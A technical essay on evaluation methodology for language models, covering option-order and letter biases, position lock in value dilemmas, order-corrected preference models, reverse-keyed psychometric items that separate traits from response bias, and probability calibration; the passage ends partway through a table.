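The average across all the versions is 0.60. "Report" averages 0.80 in first place and 0.40 in second, so first place adds 0.40. It averages 0.70 as A and 0.50 as B, so the letter A adds 0.20. The first two versions alone would also average 0.60, but they would show only the combined effect of place and letter, 0.60, which doesn't help predict how the model will behave in a product that lists options without letters. Rearranging the options doesn't remove verdict attachment, because an affirmative answer stays affirmative in any place and under any letter.

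With four options, four rotations cancel a preference for a position. They do not cancel the effects of neighbouring options, such as a moderate option looking better straight after an extreme one, because each option follows the same one in three of the four versions. Using all 24 orders balances these effects too. If the letters stay in alphabetical order, each position always has the same letter, so the effects of position and letter can't be separated. Rotating the letters independently separates them but increases the number of versions from four to 16. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reduces the work by showing every pair of items in both orders, with random identifiers instead of fixed letters. The random identifiers spread any preference for a symbol across all the options but do not measure it.

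Every extra version requires another call to the model. Evaluators who can see the model's answer probabilities can instead estimate its default preference among the letters and remove it, which takes fewer calls. For a fixed number of calls, though, trying new orders usually helps more than repeating the same one. *GYROval* cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4's agreement with human raters was 60.9% when all the calls used one order and 62.5% when they were divided between orders, at the same cost. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%.

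*GYROval* presented its options in a fixed order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that a word-based check could classify, the option that counted towards the score came second. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore score higher on nearly all of these scenarios, and a ranking of models would partly reflect that tendency. A pilot had found no substantial order effects, but its size is not on record, so it may have missed small ones.

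### The census experiment

Counterbalancing is an old technique in survey research, and its application to language models had an early, disappointing result. Researchers had begun giving models opinion surveys to work out whose views they represent. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested this method on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau questionnaire about matters such as sex, health insurance and employment. The study compared the models' rescaled letter probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

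They first kept the survey's own order and measured how evenly each model spread its answers using normalised entropy, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all answers are equally likely. People's answers vary a good deal on this measure from question to question. They split almost evenly on sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Each model's spread was about the same on both questions, and it depended more on the model's size than on the question's topic.

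Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then repeated each question with its options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders where there were too many. Across all orders, a model with no letter preference would choose each of k letters 1/k of the time, so they defined A-bias as the average probability of "A" minus 1/k. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Depending on the order of the two answers to the question about sex, GPT-2 appeared to represent a population with far too many women or far too few. Averaging over the orders removed most of the differences between base models and left their answers close to uniform on every question, whatever the model's size.

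Models with instruction or preference tuning had about as much A-bias as base models, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that fine-tuning introduced the habit. After averaging, the tuned models' answers varied more between questions than the base models' answers did, but they were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 resembled the human data most, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

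A model that picks nearly evenly among the options will most resemble whichever group's answers are spread most evenly. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found base models most aligned with people on lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked the same opinion surveys and found that these groups' answers were the most evenly spread, so the match mostly reflected how those groups answered.

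A uniform average over all orders doesn't establish that the models had no opinions. If a model always picks A, the average gives each of the k answers exactly 1/k, however the model would have answered in another format. The smallest models came close to this. Larger base models already spread their answers more evenly within a single order, so a letter habit explains less of their result, and they may really have had no preference among the answers. The questions matter too, since a model has no sex, income or health insurance to report. A uniform answer also isn't a good forecast of what a member of the public would say about having given birth. The same link between evenness and apparent alignment appeared on opinion surveys, so the census topics don't fully explain it. To interpret a uniform average, an evaluator has to look at the answers within each order before combining them.

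### When the average hides a locked answer

Won and colleagues examined how option order affects tests of values. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, mostly in Korean, and collected 40 answers per dilemma from each model, 20 in each order. On a dilemma between fairness and the greater total benefit, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose the same side 93% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order, so its average was exactly 0.50, the same as a model evenly divided between the two sides would get.

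This is position lock, giving the same answer letter when the options behind the letters change places. (The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the test cannot tell an attachment to "B" from an attachment to second place.) Won and colleagues calculate their index of how firmly a model takes sides, the concentration index, as

index = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|,

where P is the share of answers for one chosen side. A locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the index, so a low index can mean indifference, a mild leaning or a lock. To tell them apart, they also report the lock fraction, the share of dilemmas on which the model's more frequent letter was the same in both orders. The two numbers had a correlation of −0.986 across the nine models. That looks impressive but mostly follows from the definitions.

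Some apparent locks, where a model favours the same letter in both orders, will occur by chance. Suppose a model in effect tosses a coin for each answer. In 20 tosses it will favour A with probability 0.412, favour B with probability 0.412, and tie with probability 0.176. The chance that it favours the same letter in both orders is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or about 6 dilemmas in 18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus on 11, both more than chance would readily produce. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, which could be luck, and Won and colleagues leave its case undecided. The majority rule is crude because it treats a split of 11 to 9 the same as one of 20 to 0. Won and colleagues suggest that an exact test on each dilemma's letters would be sharper.

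Opus's overall index of 0.34 combines two groups of dilemmas with different scores, so "mildly committed" describes neither group. Opus averaged 0.17 on the 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven.

### How the access route changes the lock

Won and colleagues first tested each company's models through the software that users typically have, which for the Claude models was Anthropic's subscription client. They then repeated the test on the three models with the lowest indices, using the developers' raw APIs and allowing reasoning.

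| Model | Usual client | Raw interface, no reasoning | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | index 0.34, lock 0.61 | index 0.66, lock 0.39 | index 0.64, lock 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | index 0.48, lock 0.50 | index 0.79, lock 0.28 | index 0.67, lock 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | index 0.06, lock 1.00 | no usable answers | index 0.63, lock 0.22 |

DeepSeek changed the most. It answered "B" 95% of the time through a client that left it little room to reason, but with reasoning its answers followed the content of the options on most dilemmas. An auditor who saw only the first result would have reported that the model had almost no values.

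For the Claude models, reasoning explains less than it appears to from the table. Their index rose when the client changed, although reasoning was off both before and after. The lock fell further once reasoning was available, but Opus used it on only 127 of 720 attempts. Part of the client's effect probably comes from the instructions it places before the question. The generic system prompt that stopped Opus from declining to answer through the raw interface also moved its choice probabilities by 0.17 on average, and Sonnet's by 0.13. However, that prompt did not reproduce the answers Opus gave through the client.

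The result also varies with the model and the language. In English, the later Claude Opus 5 was locked on at most one of the 18 dilemmas at every level of reasoning effort, with an index between 0.93 and 0.96. In Korean, with reasoning allowed, it was locked on three. These fractions are below the floor for an indifferent model, so they aren't evidence of a lock. A clean result in one language or through one client can't be assumed to hold in another.

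### Disagreements that survive, and how to report the rest

A locked model averages about 0.50, so it can't appear firmly on the opposite side from another model. Won and colleagues therefore trust disagreements in direction, where one model's average is at least 0.10 above 0.50 and the other's is at least 0.10 below. By this standard, xAI's Grok-3 really disagreed with several other models. Between 73% and 88% of its measured distance from them came from dilemmas on which the two models being compared took opposite sides. With a stricter margin of 0.16, the range was 62–88%. The intervals are wide because there were only 18 dilemmas, so the evidence that Grok-3 disagreed with these models is stronger than the estimate of how much.

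Disagreements between models from the same company held up less well. Opus and Sonnet took opposite sides on seven dilemmas by the naive count, but on only two with the 0.10 margin. A lack of disagreement is also no evidence of agreement, since DeepSeek disagreed with no other model under the usual client because it wasn't responding to the dilemmas.

The remaining quantity, how strongly two models favour the same side, is where a lock does its damage. Won and colleagues give a five-step procedure for reporting it:

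1. Ask every question in both orders.
2. For each question, record whether the model's more frequent letter is the same in both orders.
3. Report the lock fraction beside the concentration index, and never in its place.
4. Compare the lock fraction and its uncertainty interval with the chance floor, using a tolerance fixed in advance. Until this rules out a lock, treat a low index as uninterpretable.
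5. If the lock is more than trivial, also report the index for the questions on which the letter followed the content, and label it as applying to those questions only.

Refusals should be filtered out before comparing answers across orders and labels. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of 40 answers, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". An early parser extracted a letter from these replies, which made the dilemma appear locked. When Won and colleagues counted only replies that began with A or B, the lock disappeared.

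### Estimating the order effect instead of averaging it away

Averaging discards the difference between the two orders. The alternative is to keep both results and estimate the order effect along with the preference. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a score and predicts each choice from the difference between two scores. Statisticians added a term for order in the 1970s. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply it to language models that judge pairs of answers:

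ln( P / (1 − P) ) = sᵢ − sⱼ + a·b

P is the probability of choosing option i over option j, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which is zero at P = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. The options' scores are sᵢ and sⱼ. The sign a is +1 when i comes first and −1 when i comes second. The order effect b is positive for a model that favours the first option.

If a model chooses an option 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41. Half their sum, 0.49, is the difference in scores with the order effect removed, and it corresponds to a probability of 0.62. Half the difference between the log-odds, 0.90, is the order effect.

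The simple average of 0.80 and 0.40 is 0.60, so here the two methods give almost the same result. They differ more when the order effect is large. A model that chooses an option 99% of the time when it is listed first and 50% when it is listed second has an average of 0.75 and a corrected preference of 0.91. Cai and colleagues prove that when there is an order effect, averaging always pulls a preference towards 0.5 but never past it. An evaluator can therefore safely use the average to find which of two options a model prefers, but not to measure how strongly it prefers that option, for instance to compute the rate at which it trades one good for another.

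The shrinkage also differs from pair to pair, so in general no single set of scores fits the averaged probabilities exactly. *OSCAR* (2026) calculates the worst case for a judge whose true sensitivity to quality is 1. As the order effect rose from 0 to 4 in log-odds, the estimated sensitivity fell to 0.08 when the fit left out position, but stayed at 1 when the fit included it. Averaging the two orders before fitting can still leave the estimate too low, which makes a careful judge with a strong position habit look careless.

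Whether the data can separate b, the bias toward the first option, from the options' scores depends on which comparisons the evaluator ran. Showing one pair in both orders is enough to identify b, provided that chains of comparisons connect all the options. A cycle can also identify b without any swapped pair. If X comes first against Y, Y first against Z, and Z first against X, adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves 3b. The evaluator can't identify b if a new system's answers always come first and the old systems' answers always come second, because a preference for the first answer then looks the same as a preference for the new system, however many comparisons the evaluator collects.

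Cai and colleagues tested the order term on three sets of human preferences, using five models known to be sensitive to order. When only 5% of comparisons used the swapped order, a fit that pooled the models and ignored order was much worse at predicting human choices. Fits with the order term stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone.

The formula assumes that a model's order effect is the same for all pairs, and it cannot recover a preference if the model always gives the same letter. If a model answers "B" 20 times out of 20 in both orders, both log-odds are infinite and their sum is undefined. Access to the model's internal scores can help. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read the log-odds of the two answer letters directly from open-weight models and take half the difference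 between a menu and its mirror image. If the log-odds of "A" over "B" are 5 when A is the safer portfolio and 3 when A is the riskier one, the model would answer "A" at least 95% of the time either way, but half the difference is 1, a preference of 0.73 for the safer portfolio. This measures a leaning inside the model, which will still almost always answer "A" when asked.

A forced choice also gives a model no direct way to express indifference. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot replies, fits a version with a third answer for ties. The chances of choosing A, choosing B and calling a tie are in the proportion

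v_A·e^δ : v_B : ν·√(v_A·v_B·e^δ),

where v_A and v_B are the strengths of the two options, δ is the order effect and ν is the readiness to call a tie.

### Why order matters most between nearly equal options

The order term has the largest effect when a model is close to undecided, which matches the pattern that Huang and Ok and colleagues found. With b = 0.90, moving an option from second to first place raises its probability of being chosen by 42 percentage points when the two options are equally good, but by only 9 points when one option leads by 3 in log-odds.

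Buchanan and Foster offered models a choice between two identical portfolios. An unbiased model would choose each label half the time. They scored models from 0 for always giving the same label to 1 for an even split. Nine of the twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, scored below 0.1, which means they gave one label more than 95% of the time. Yet all twelve preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever there was one. This result uses answers corrected for position, so it doesn't show that the models' raw choices were right in every order.

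Mazeika and colleagues go further and argue that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when the format doesn't offer that as an answer. In one of their examples, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and a rival offer, but consistently picked the car once they reduced the rival offer. They also found that order effects were rarer in larger models and that utilities fitted the data much better after averaging over orders. The better fit is weak evidence for their reading, since averaging would help in much the same way if the letter habit had nothing to do with indifference. The car example is stronger evidence, because a small change in content overcame the habit.

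On that reading, averaging a lock to 0.50 gives the right answer. Won and colleagues' DeepSeek results are hard to reconcile with that reading as a general rule, since the model was locked on every dilemma without reasoning but favored one option on most of them with reasoning. One could reply that it was indifferent until it reasoned. The dispute is easier to settle by testing each question separately, making one option steadily better and recording when the model's chosen letter changes. If a slight improvement changes the letter, the model was close to indifferent. If the model keeps choosing the same letter even when that option is plainly worse, it isn't responding to the options, and the 0.50 doesn't measure its preference.

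Order can decide a large share of choices even in a balanced experiment. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a study by Laurito and colleagues in which models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, paper or film, with each pair shown in both orders. In the 27 runs with usable records, the share of items on which the model chose the same position both times ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Some of this is noise, because a model choosing at random would pick the same position twice on half the items. But some models clearly favoured one position. One chose the first text 92% of the time, and another chose the second about 90% of the time.

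The compression towards 0.5 can also create a false difference. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, about 20 points less often than it chose other models' descriptions, which made it look as if the model disliked its own writing. But its choice depended on position for 72% of the items with its own text and only 26% of the others. Among items on which it made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own text 83% of the time, 2 points more often than it chose other models' descriptions.

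Dropping the items where position decided the answer is a useful check, but it removes the close calls and keeps the clearest preferences, so the remaining share overstates how firm the model's preferences are. Żatuchin recommends recording the position of the chosen option on every trial and modelling its effect. The original study's public records lacked the position for most runs, so nobody can tell from the averages which choices followed the text and which followed the order.

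## Using reverse-worded items to separate traits from response bias

Many tests, most of them taken from psychology, ask a model to rate statements instead of choosing between options. On a personality questionnaire, a model rates how well a statement such as "I worry about things" describes it. On the PVQ-40, a values questionnaire, it reads a short description of a person and picks one of six answers, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". The prompts appear in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025). Tests of risk-taking combine statements about risky habits with choices between lotteries.

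Evaluators usually send one item per request, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires this way. Each request contained the questionnaire's instructions, the response scale and one statement, and told the model to reply with a single integer. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used a similar procedure for questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They used strict instructions to reduce refusals and averaged the numbers into a score. With Plisiecki and colleagues' neutral prompt, about 7% of requests produced no usable number, and only two of the 50 models completed a questionnaire about coping with problems.

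If agreeing with every statement raises the trait score, a high score could come from the trait or from a tendency to agree, so the evaluator also needs statements where agreeing lowers the score. For neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. The two work like a flip pair of yes/no questions, but with ratings.

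### Estimating the trait and the bias

The response model for a rating scale was x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε, where m is the midpoint, θ the trait, b the bias, ε noise and k the keying, +1 for forward items and −1 for reversed ones. Averaging over many items makes the noise small. The mean rating of the forward items, F, and of the reversed items, R, are then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

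trait estimate = m + (F − R)/2

bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5 average 4.2 on the forward neuroticism items and 3.8 on the reversed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 and its bias estimate is 4.0 − 3 = 1.0. The model describes itself as close to average but tends to give high numbers. An evaluator would have reported a very anxious model with a score of 4.2 from the forward items alone, or a calm one with a score of 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 from the reversed items alone.

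Standard scoring converts the reversed answers in this way and averages all the items together. If p is the share of reversed items, the result is θ + b(1 − 2p), so the bias cancels only when half the items are reversed. With a quarter reversed, the model in the example would score 3.7. An unbalanced questionnaire can still give both estimates if it has enough items of each kind and the evaluator averages each kind separately.

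On a five-point scale, the trait estimate's distance from the midpoint and the size of the estimated bias cannot add up to more than 2, because answers cannot go past the ends of the scale. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a bias of 2.0, which forces its trait estimate to 3.0. That 3.0 is not evidence of an average personality, just as an average of 0.50 is not evidence that a position-locked model is undecided.

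### Personality scores in models and people

Meyer and colleagues used this method to test whether differences between models' scores come from traits or from bias. They gave a 300-item personality inventory to 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary models, and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. The inventory measures five broad traits, and 40–60% of the items for each trait are reversed. They presented each item in a new conversation, with random sampling switched off.

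For each trait, they correlated the forward means with the reversed means across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reversed means, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive, because bias shifts both means in the same direction. In the response model, the covariance of the two means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait.

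| Trait | Correlation in models | Correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

If trait and bias are independent, a correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation between respondents. For neuroticism, that is 84% in models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, the shares are 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people. Excluding the five models that gave every item the same number lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, but bias still accounts for about 78–87% of the systematic variation between the remaining models.

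Even a small bias can account for a large share of the differences between models. This would happen if developers had trained all their models to describe themselves as equally agreeable, because the models would then vary little in that trait. The size of the bias therefore matters too. The proprietary models had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. They were less biased than the open-weight models, although ten models are too few for firm conclusions. Among the open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait.

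Some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so an evaluator can't correct for agreeableness by subtracting the same amount from every model's score. That subtraction would make the scores of models that favour low numbers less accurate.

### Why a consistent questionnaire may measure only bias

Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, which is how strongly the answers to its items correlate with one another. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha,

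α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is now the number of items and r the average correlation between pairs of items, after converting the reversed ones. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 have an alpha of 0.94, which most researchers would take as good evidence of a single underlying trait.

A shared response bias can make items correlate just as a trait does. The covariance between two forward items is the trait variance plus the bias variance, so they correlate strongly even if respondents don't differ in the trait. The covariance between a forward item and a converted reversed item is the trait variance minus the bias variance. Adding reversed items should therefore lower a questionnaire's consistency much more if that consistency came from bias than if it came from a trait.

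Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 scales and tasks: the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. In models, the share of reversed items predicted the average correlation between items almost perfectly (r = −0.95). Where almost all items were forward-keyed, the average correlation was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. Where the keying was balanced, the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52. Among people the relationship was much weaker (r = −0.41), and balanced scales still had clearly positive internal consistency. The result for models held in all ten combinations of prompting and scoring method tested, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95.

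Human surveys provide more extreme examples. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, describe experiments in which Maul gave people statements in dummy Latin, and then items that were just a number. Alpha was 0.96 both times. Arias and colleagues also simulated 200 respondents who followed four response styles, with no trait behind any answer. Alpha was 0.87, and a statistical model with one underlying factor fitted the data very well. A high alpha shows that respondents differ systematically, but not that they differ in what the questionnaire is about.

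An evaluator could also make a biased model look anxious or calm by choosing which items to score, because forward items alone give a score of θ + b and reversed items alone give θ − b. Meyer and colleagues drew two profiles for every model, one from forward items and one from reversed items, using the 14 scales and tasks with enough of both. Their index of average bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across models, with a mean of 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. The average person scored 0.09, but that figure comes from pooled answers, in which different people's opposite biases cancel.

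The index was higher for risk (0.51) than for personality (0.30), so replacing self-descriptions with decisions does not remove response bias. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will appear risk-seeking.

### Could the models be misreading the reversed items?

A model that misunderstood reversed items would also appear biased. Suppose a respondent has a neuroticism of 4 and no bias, but overlooks the word "not" and reads every reversed item as a forward one. The forward and reversed items will both have a mean of 4.0, which gives a trait estimate of 3.0 and a bias estimate of 1.0, so the trait's entire distance from the midpoint appears as bias. If the respondent misreads only a fraction q of the reversed items, that fraction of the distance appears as bias.

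Current models make mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models factual, logical and visual questions, and then inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37–71% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. These questions are odd, though, and a model might treat the negation as a slip by the user. Rating "I do not worry" is a more ordinary task, so the error rate may be lower there.

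Meyer and colleagues checked the objection by dropping every reversed personality item that contained a negation. The correlations between forward and reversed means changed by only −0.03 to +0.08, and all five stayed strongly positive. An impulsiveness questionnaire with a negation in only 1 of its 30 items also followed the general pattern. Overlooking "not" therefore can't explain most of the bias in their results, although it could still matter on a questionnaire that relies on negated items.

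The direction of the apparent bias can also help distinguish misreading from a preference for high numbers. Misreading pushes the bias estimate towards whichever side of the midpoint the trait is on. If a model that describes itself as agreeable and calm misreads items, its estimated bias would be positive on agreeableness and negative on neuroticism, whereas a preference for high numbers would make both estimates positive. Meyer and colleagues report that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, especially within a single inventory, which fits a preference for certain numbers better than misreading.

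Misreading and bias are easy to confuse. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". If a model takes a side, its agreement rates for the two statements should add up to 1. For four small open-weight models, the sum fell short of 1 by 0.54 on average, which Elkins and Chun attribute to the models overlooking negation. A bias towards "disagree" would also lower the sum. In the robbery dilemma, these models agreed 52% of the time that the man should rob the store and never agreed that he should not. Models that overlooked "not" would have agreed with each statement about half the time, so a bias towards "disagree" is the better explanation, at least for that dilemma.

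### Reversed items that are not true opposites

The estimates also depend on the reversed items being real opposites of the forward ones. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, show how a respondent can answer honestly and still look biased. Their example is a questionnaire about height:

| Statement | Tall person | Person of average height | Short person |
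|---|---|---|---|
| "I am tall" | agrees | disagrees | disagrees |
| "I am short" | disagrees | disagrees | agrees |
| "I am not tall" | disagrees | agrees | agrees |
| "I am not short" | agrees | agrees | disagrees |

If agreeing counts as 4 and disagreeing as 2, a person of average height who sees only "I am tall" and "I am short" disagrees with both and scores 2 on each. The formulas correctly give a trait of 3 but wrongly give a bias of −1. Using all four statements solves this. The forward items ("tall" and "not short") and the reversed items ("short" and "not tall") then both average 3, so the bias estimate is 0. However, half the statements now contain "not", which a model may misread.

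Questionnaires about inner life have a similar problem when a language model answers them. A model that avoids claiming feelings might disagree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", while a model that readily claims them might agree with both. The formulas would count the disagreement as negative bias and the agreement as positive bias, even though both models responded to the content.

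Plisiecki and colleagues found evidence of such a difference. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance between their 50 models' questionnaire scores. Agreement with an item tended to correlate more positively with this component the more the item concerned inner life, even after they accounted for other item features. The component may also contain some ordinary response bias, since they did not build their scores from balanced sets of forward and reversed items. A reluctance to claim feelings could explain part of the bias that Meyer and colleagues measured, and why it ran in both directions. It can't explain why a model gives the same number 300 times or prefers one option in a lottery task. An evaluator can check for this reluctance by also asking the model to answer as a typical person would. If the bias is smaller in those answers, part of it probably came from what the model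 was willing to say about itself.

Tasks can have imperfect opposites too. In one of Meyer and colleagues' gambling tasks, the risky option changed position when the gamble switched between gains and losses. A model that really took more risks to avoid losses than to make gains would therefore have appeared to favour one position.

*Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues against using reversed items at all, because a reversed item may measure a second, related concept. Fatigue, for instance, is not simply a lack of fitness. A weak correlation between forward and reversed items could therefore mean that they measure two traits. But two loosely related traits would not produce the strongly positive correlations found in models. Models that scored higher on a trait also tended to score higher on its opposite.

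Reverse wording does not remove the habit of giving flattering answers. A model with this habit agrees that it stays calm and disagrees that it worries, which lowers its estimated neuroticism but leaves its bias estimate unchanged. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) deals with this by having models choose between statements that are about equally flattering. Because the model is again choosing between options, the evaluator has to swap their order.

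### Individuality in ratings of words

A lack of trait differences on a personality inventory does not mean that models have no stable differences. Kriegmair and Wulff, whose ten models rated more than 100,000 words, looked for individuality in how each model responded to particular words. They divided every rating into five parts:

rating = overall mean + word + model + (word × model) + noise

The word term is the part of a word's rating that the models share, and the model term is a model's tendency to give higher or lower ratings than the others on a given scale. The word × model interaction is the part of a rating specific to one model and one word. On a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine), if a model rates every word a point higher than the others do, the difference goes into the model term, but if it does so only for "engineer" and a few other words, the difference goes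 into the interaction. Each model rated each word five times, which separates the interaction from noise.

The interaction accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for a word's pleasantness to 34.0% for its association with gender. In simulated data without an interaction, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% to it. Each model's deviations also formed a pattern across scales. Its deviations on 13 scales explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much of its deviations on the remaining scale as other models' deviations did.

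This does not contradict Meyer and colleagues' result, because the percentages measure different things. Their 81–90% is a share of the differences between models after averaging over all the items for a trait. Averaging removes a model's reactions to particular items, which their response model treats as noise. The 16.9% is the share of all variation in single ratings that comes from such reactions. A model could have the same level of extraversion as other models and still rate many words differently.

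Kriegmair and Wulff used almost no reversed scales, so their method separates habit from content less cleanly. If a model had a real general outlook, such as a tendency to see moral significance in everything, the model term would include it and treat it as habit. The formula would also miss some habits, because it removes only a constant shift. If one model uses 1 and 7 where the others use 2 and 6, it will rate some words higher than they do and others lower, and this habit will count as individuality. Pleasantness was the only scale they built from two opposite ratings, subtracting how negative a word is from how positive it is, and it had the lowest share of individuality. That may only be because models largely agree about which words are pleasant. Giving the other scales in both directions would show how much of the 16.9% remains.

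### Building and reporting a balanced questionnaire

An evaluator should use as many reversed items as forward ones for each trait, and in choice tasks assign the risky or harmful option to each letter equally often. For reversed items, opposite words are usually safer than negations. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for human questionnaires, warns that a negated statement is not the exact opposite of the original and that adding "not" is especially likely to confuse people. It can still be worth including a few negated versions as a check. If a model rates "I am tense" and "I am not tense" alike but responds sensibly to "I am relaxed", it has probably misread the negation. The evaluator can also ask the model, in a separate request, what agreeing with each item would imply about a person.

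Even when the paired items are perfect opposites, the bias estimate combines a preference for agreeing with a preference for high numbers or for a position in the list of options. To separate these, the evaluator gives the whole questionnaire again with the scale reversed, so that 5 means "strongly disagree", and converts the answers back so that high numbers mean agreement. A preference for agreeing then keeps its sign, while a preference for high numbers or their position changes sign. If the bias is 0.8 with the usual scale and 0.2 with the reversed one, the preference for agreeing is half the sum, 0.5, and the preference for high numbers or their position is half the difference, 0.3.

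Reversing the scale is not a substitute for reversing the items, since Meyer and colleagues found the same link between keying and consistency with either scale direction. They suggest that reversing the scale for only half the items might separate trait from bias without rewriting any items, but they did not test this. A preference for agreeing would still raise the score on every item. Scale direction can have a large effect, and Jung and colleagues found that reversing the answer options made models' answers much less consistent than changing small details of the wording did.

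For each trait, the report should give the trait and bias estimates side by side, along with the forward and reversed means, the number of items of each kind and the share of missing answers. Resampling the items gives an interval for each estimate. Two models can both have a trait estimate of 3.2 even if one has a bias of 0 and the other a bias of 1.7. The first model has described itself as close to average, but the second has given nearly the highest rating to every item, so its 3.2 is weak evidence about the trait.

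## Correcting answer probabilities for a model's default preferences

When an evaluator can see a model's answer probabilities, they can use answer-probability calibration, which takes less work than swapping options or rewording items. This method estimates how much the model favours each answer regardless of the question, then removes that default from the model's probabilities. (In statistics, "calibration" more often means checking whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.) Researchers developed these corrections for knowledge tests and text classification, where accuracy shows whether a correction helped. Value questions offer no such check, and a correction that works on a knowledge test can erase a real preference on a value test.

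### Reading and dividing the probabilities

The corrections start from the model's next-token probabilities for the possible answers, rescaled to sum to one. Models often have separate tokens for "Yes" with and without a leading space, so *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) adds their probabilities. An answer such as "strongly agree" takes several tokens, and the number of tokens can itself make an answer more or less probable. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts for length before removing the model's default preference.

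Because rescaling can hide a likely refusal, the evaluator should first check the total probability of the answer tokens. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, call this the answer mass. With one OpenAI model, a fault in the prompt template gave an answer mass of 0.000, yet the most probable letters looked like plausible answers. On another task, Zhang and colleagues excluded three models with answer masses of 0.41, 0.71 and 0.98.

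The corrections share one assumption, that each observed probability is proportional to a default multiplied by a preference based on content. If p(i) is the observed probability of answer i and p₀(i) its default, the corrected probability is

q(i) = [p(i) / p₀(i)] / Σⱼ [p(j) / p₀(j)].

In this example, the correction moves the answer from A to B:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
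| Default | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Observed divided by default | 0.875 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

B has a higher corrected probability than A whenever A's default is more than 0.35/0.30 = 1.17 times B's. A moderate error in the estimated default would therefore change the corrected probabilities here but not which of the two is higher.

The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the default. All of them need the answer probabilities.

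| Method | Estimate of the default | Questions needed | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Answer probabilities when the prompt contains no real question | None | About three per prompt format |
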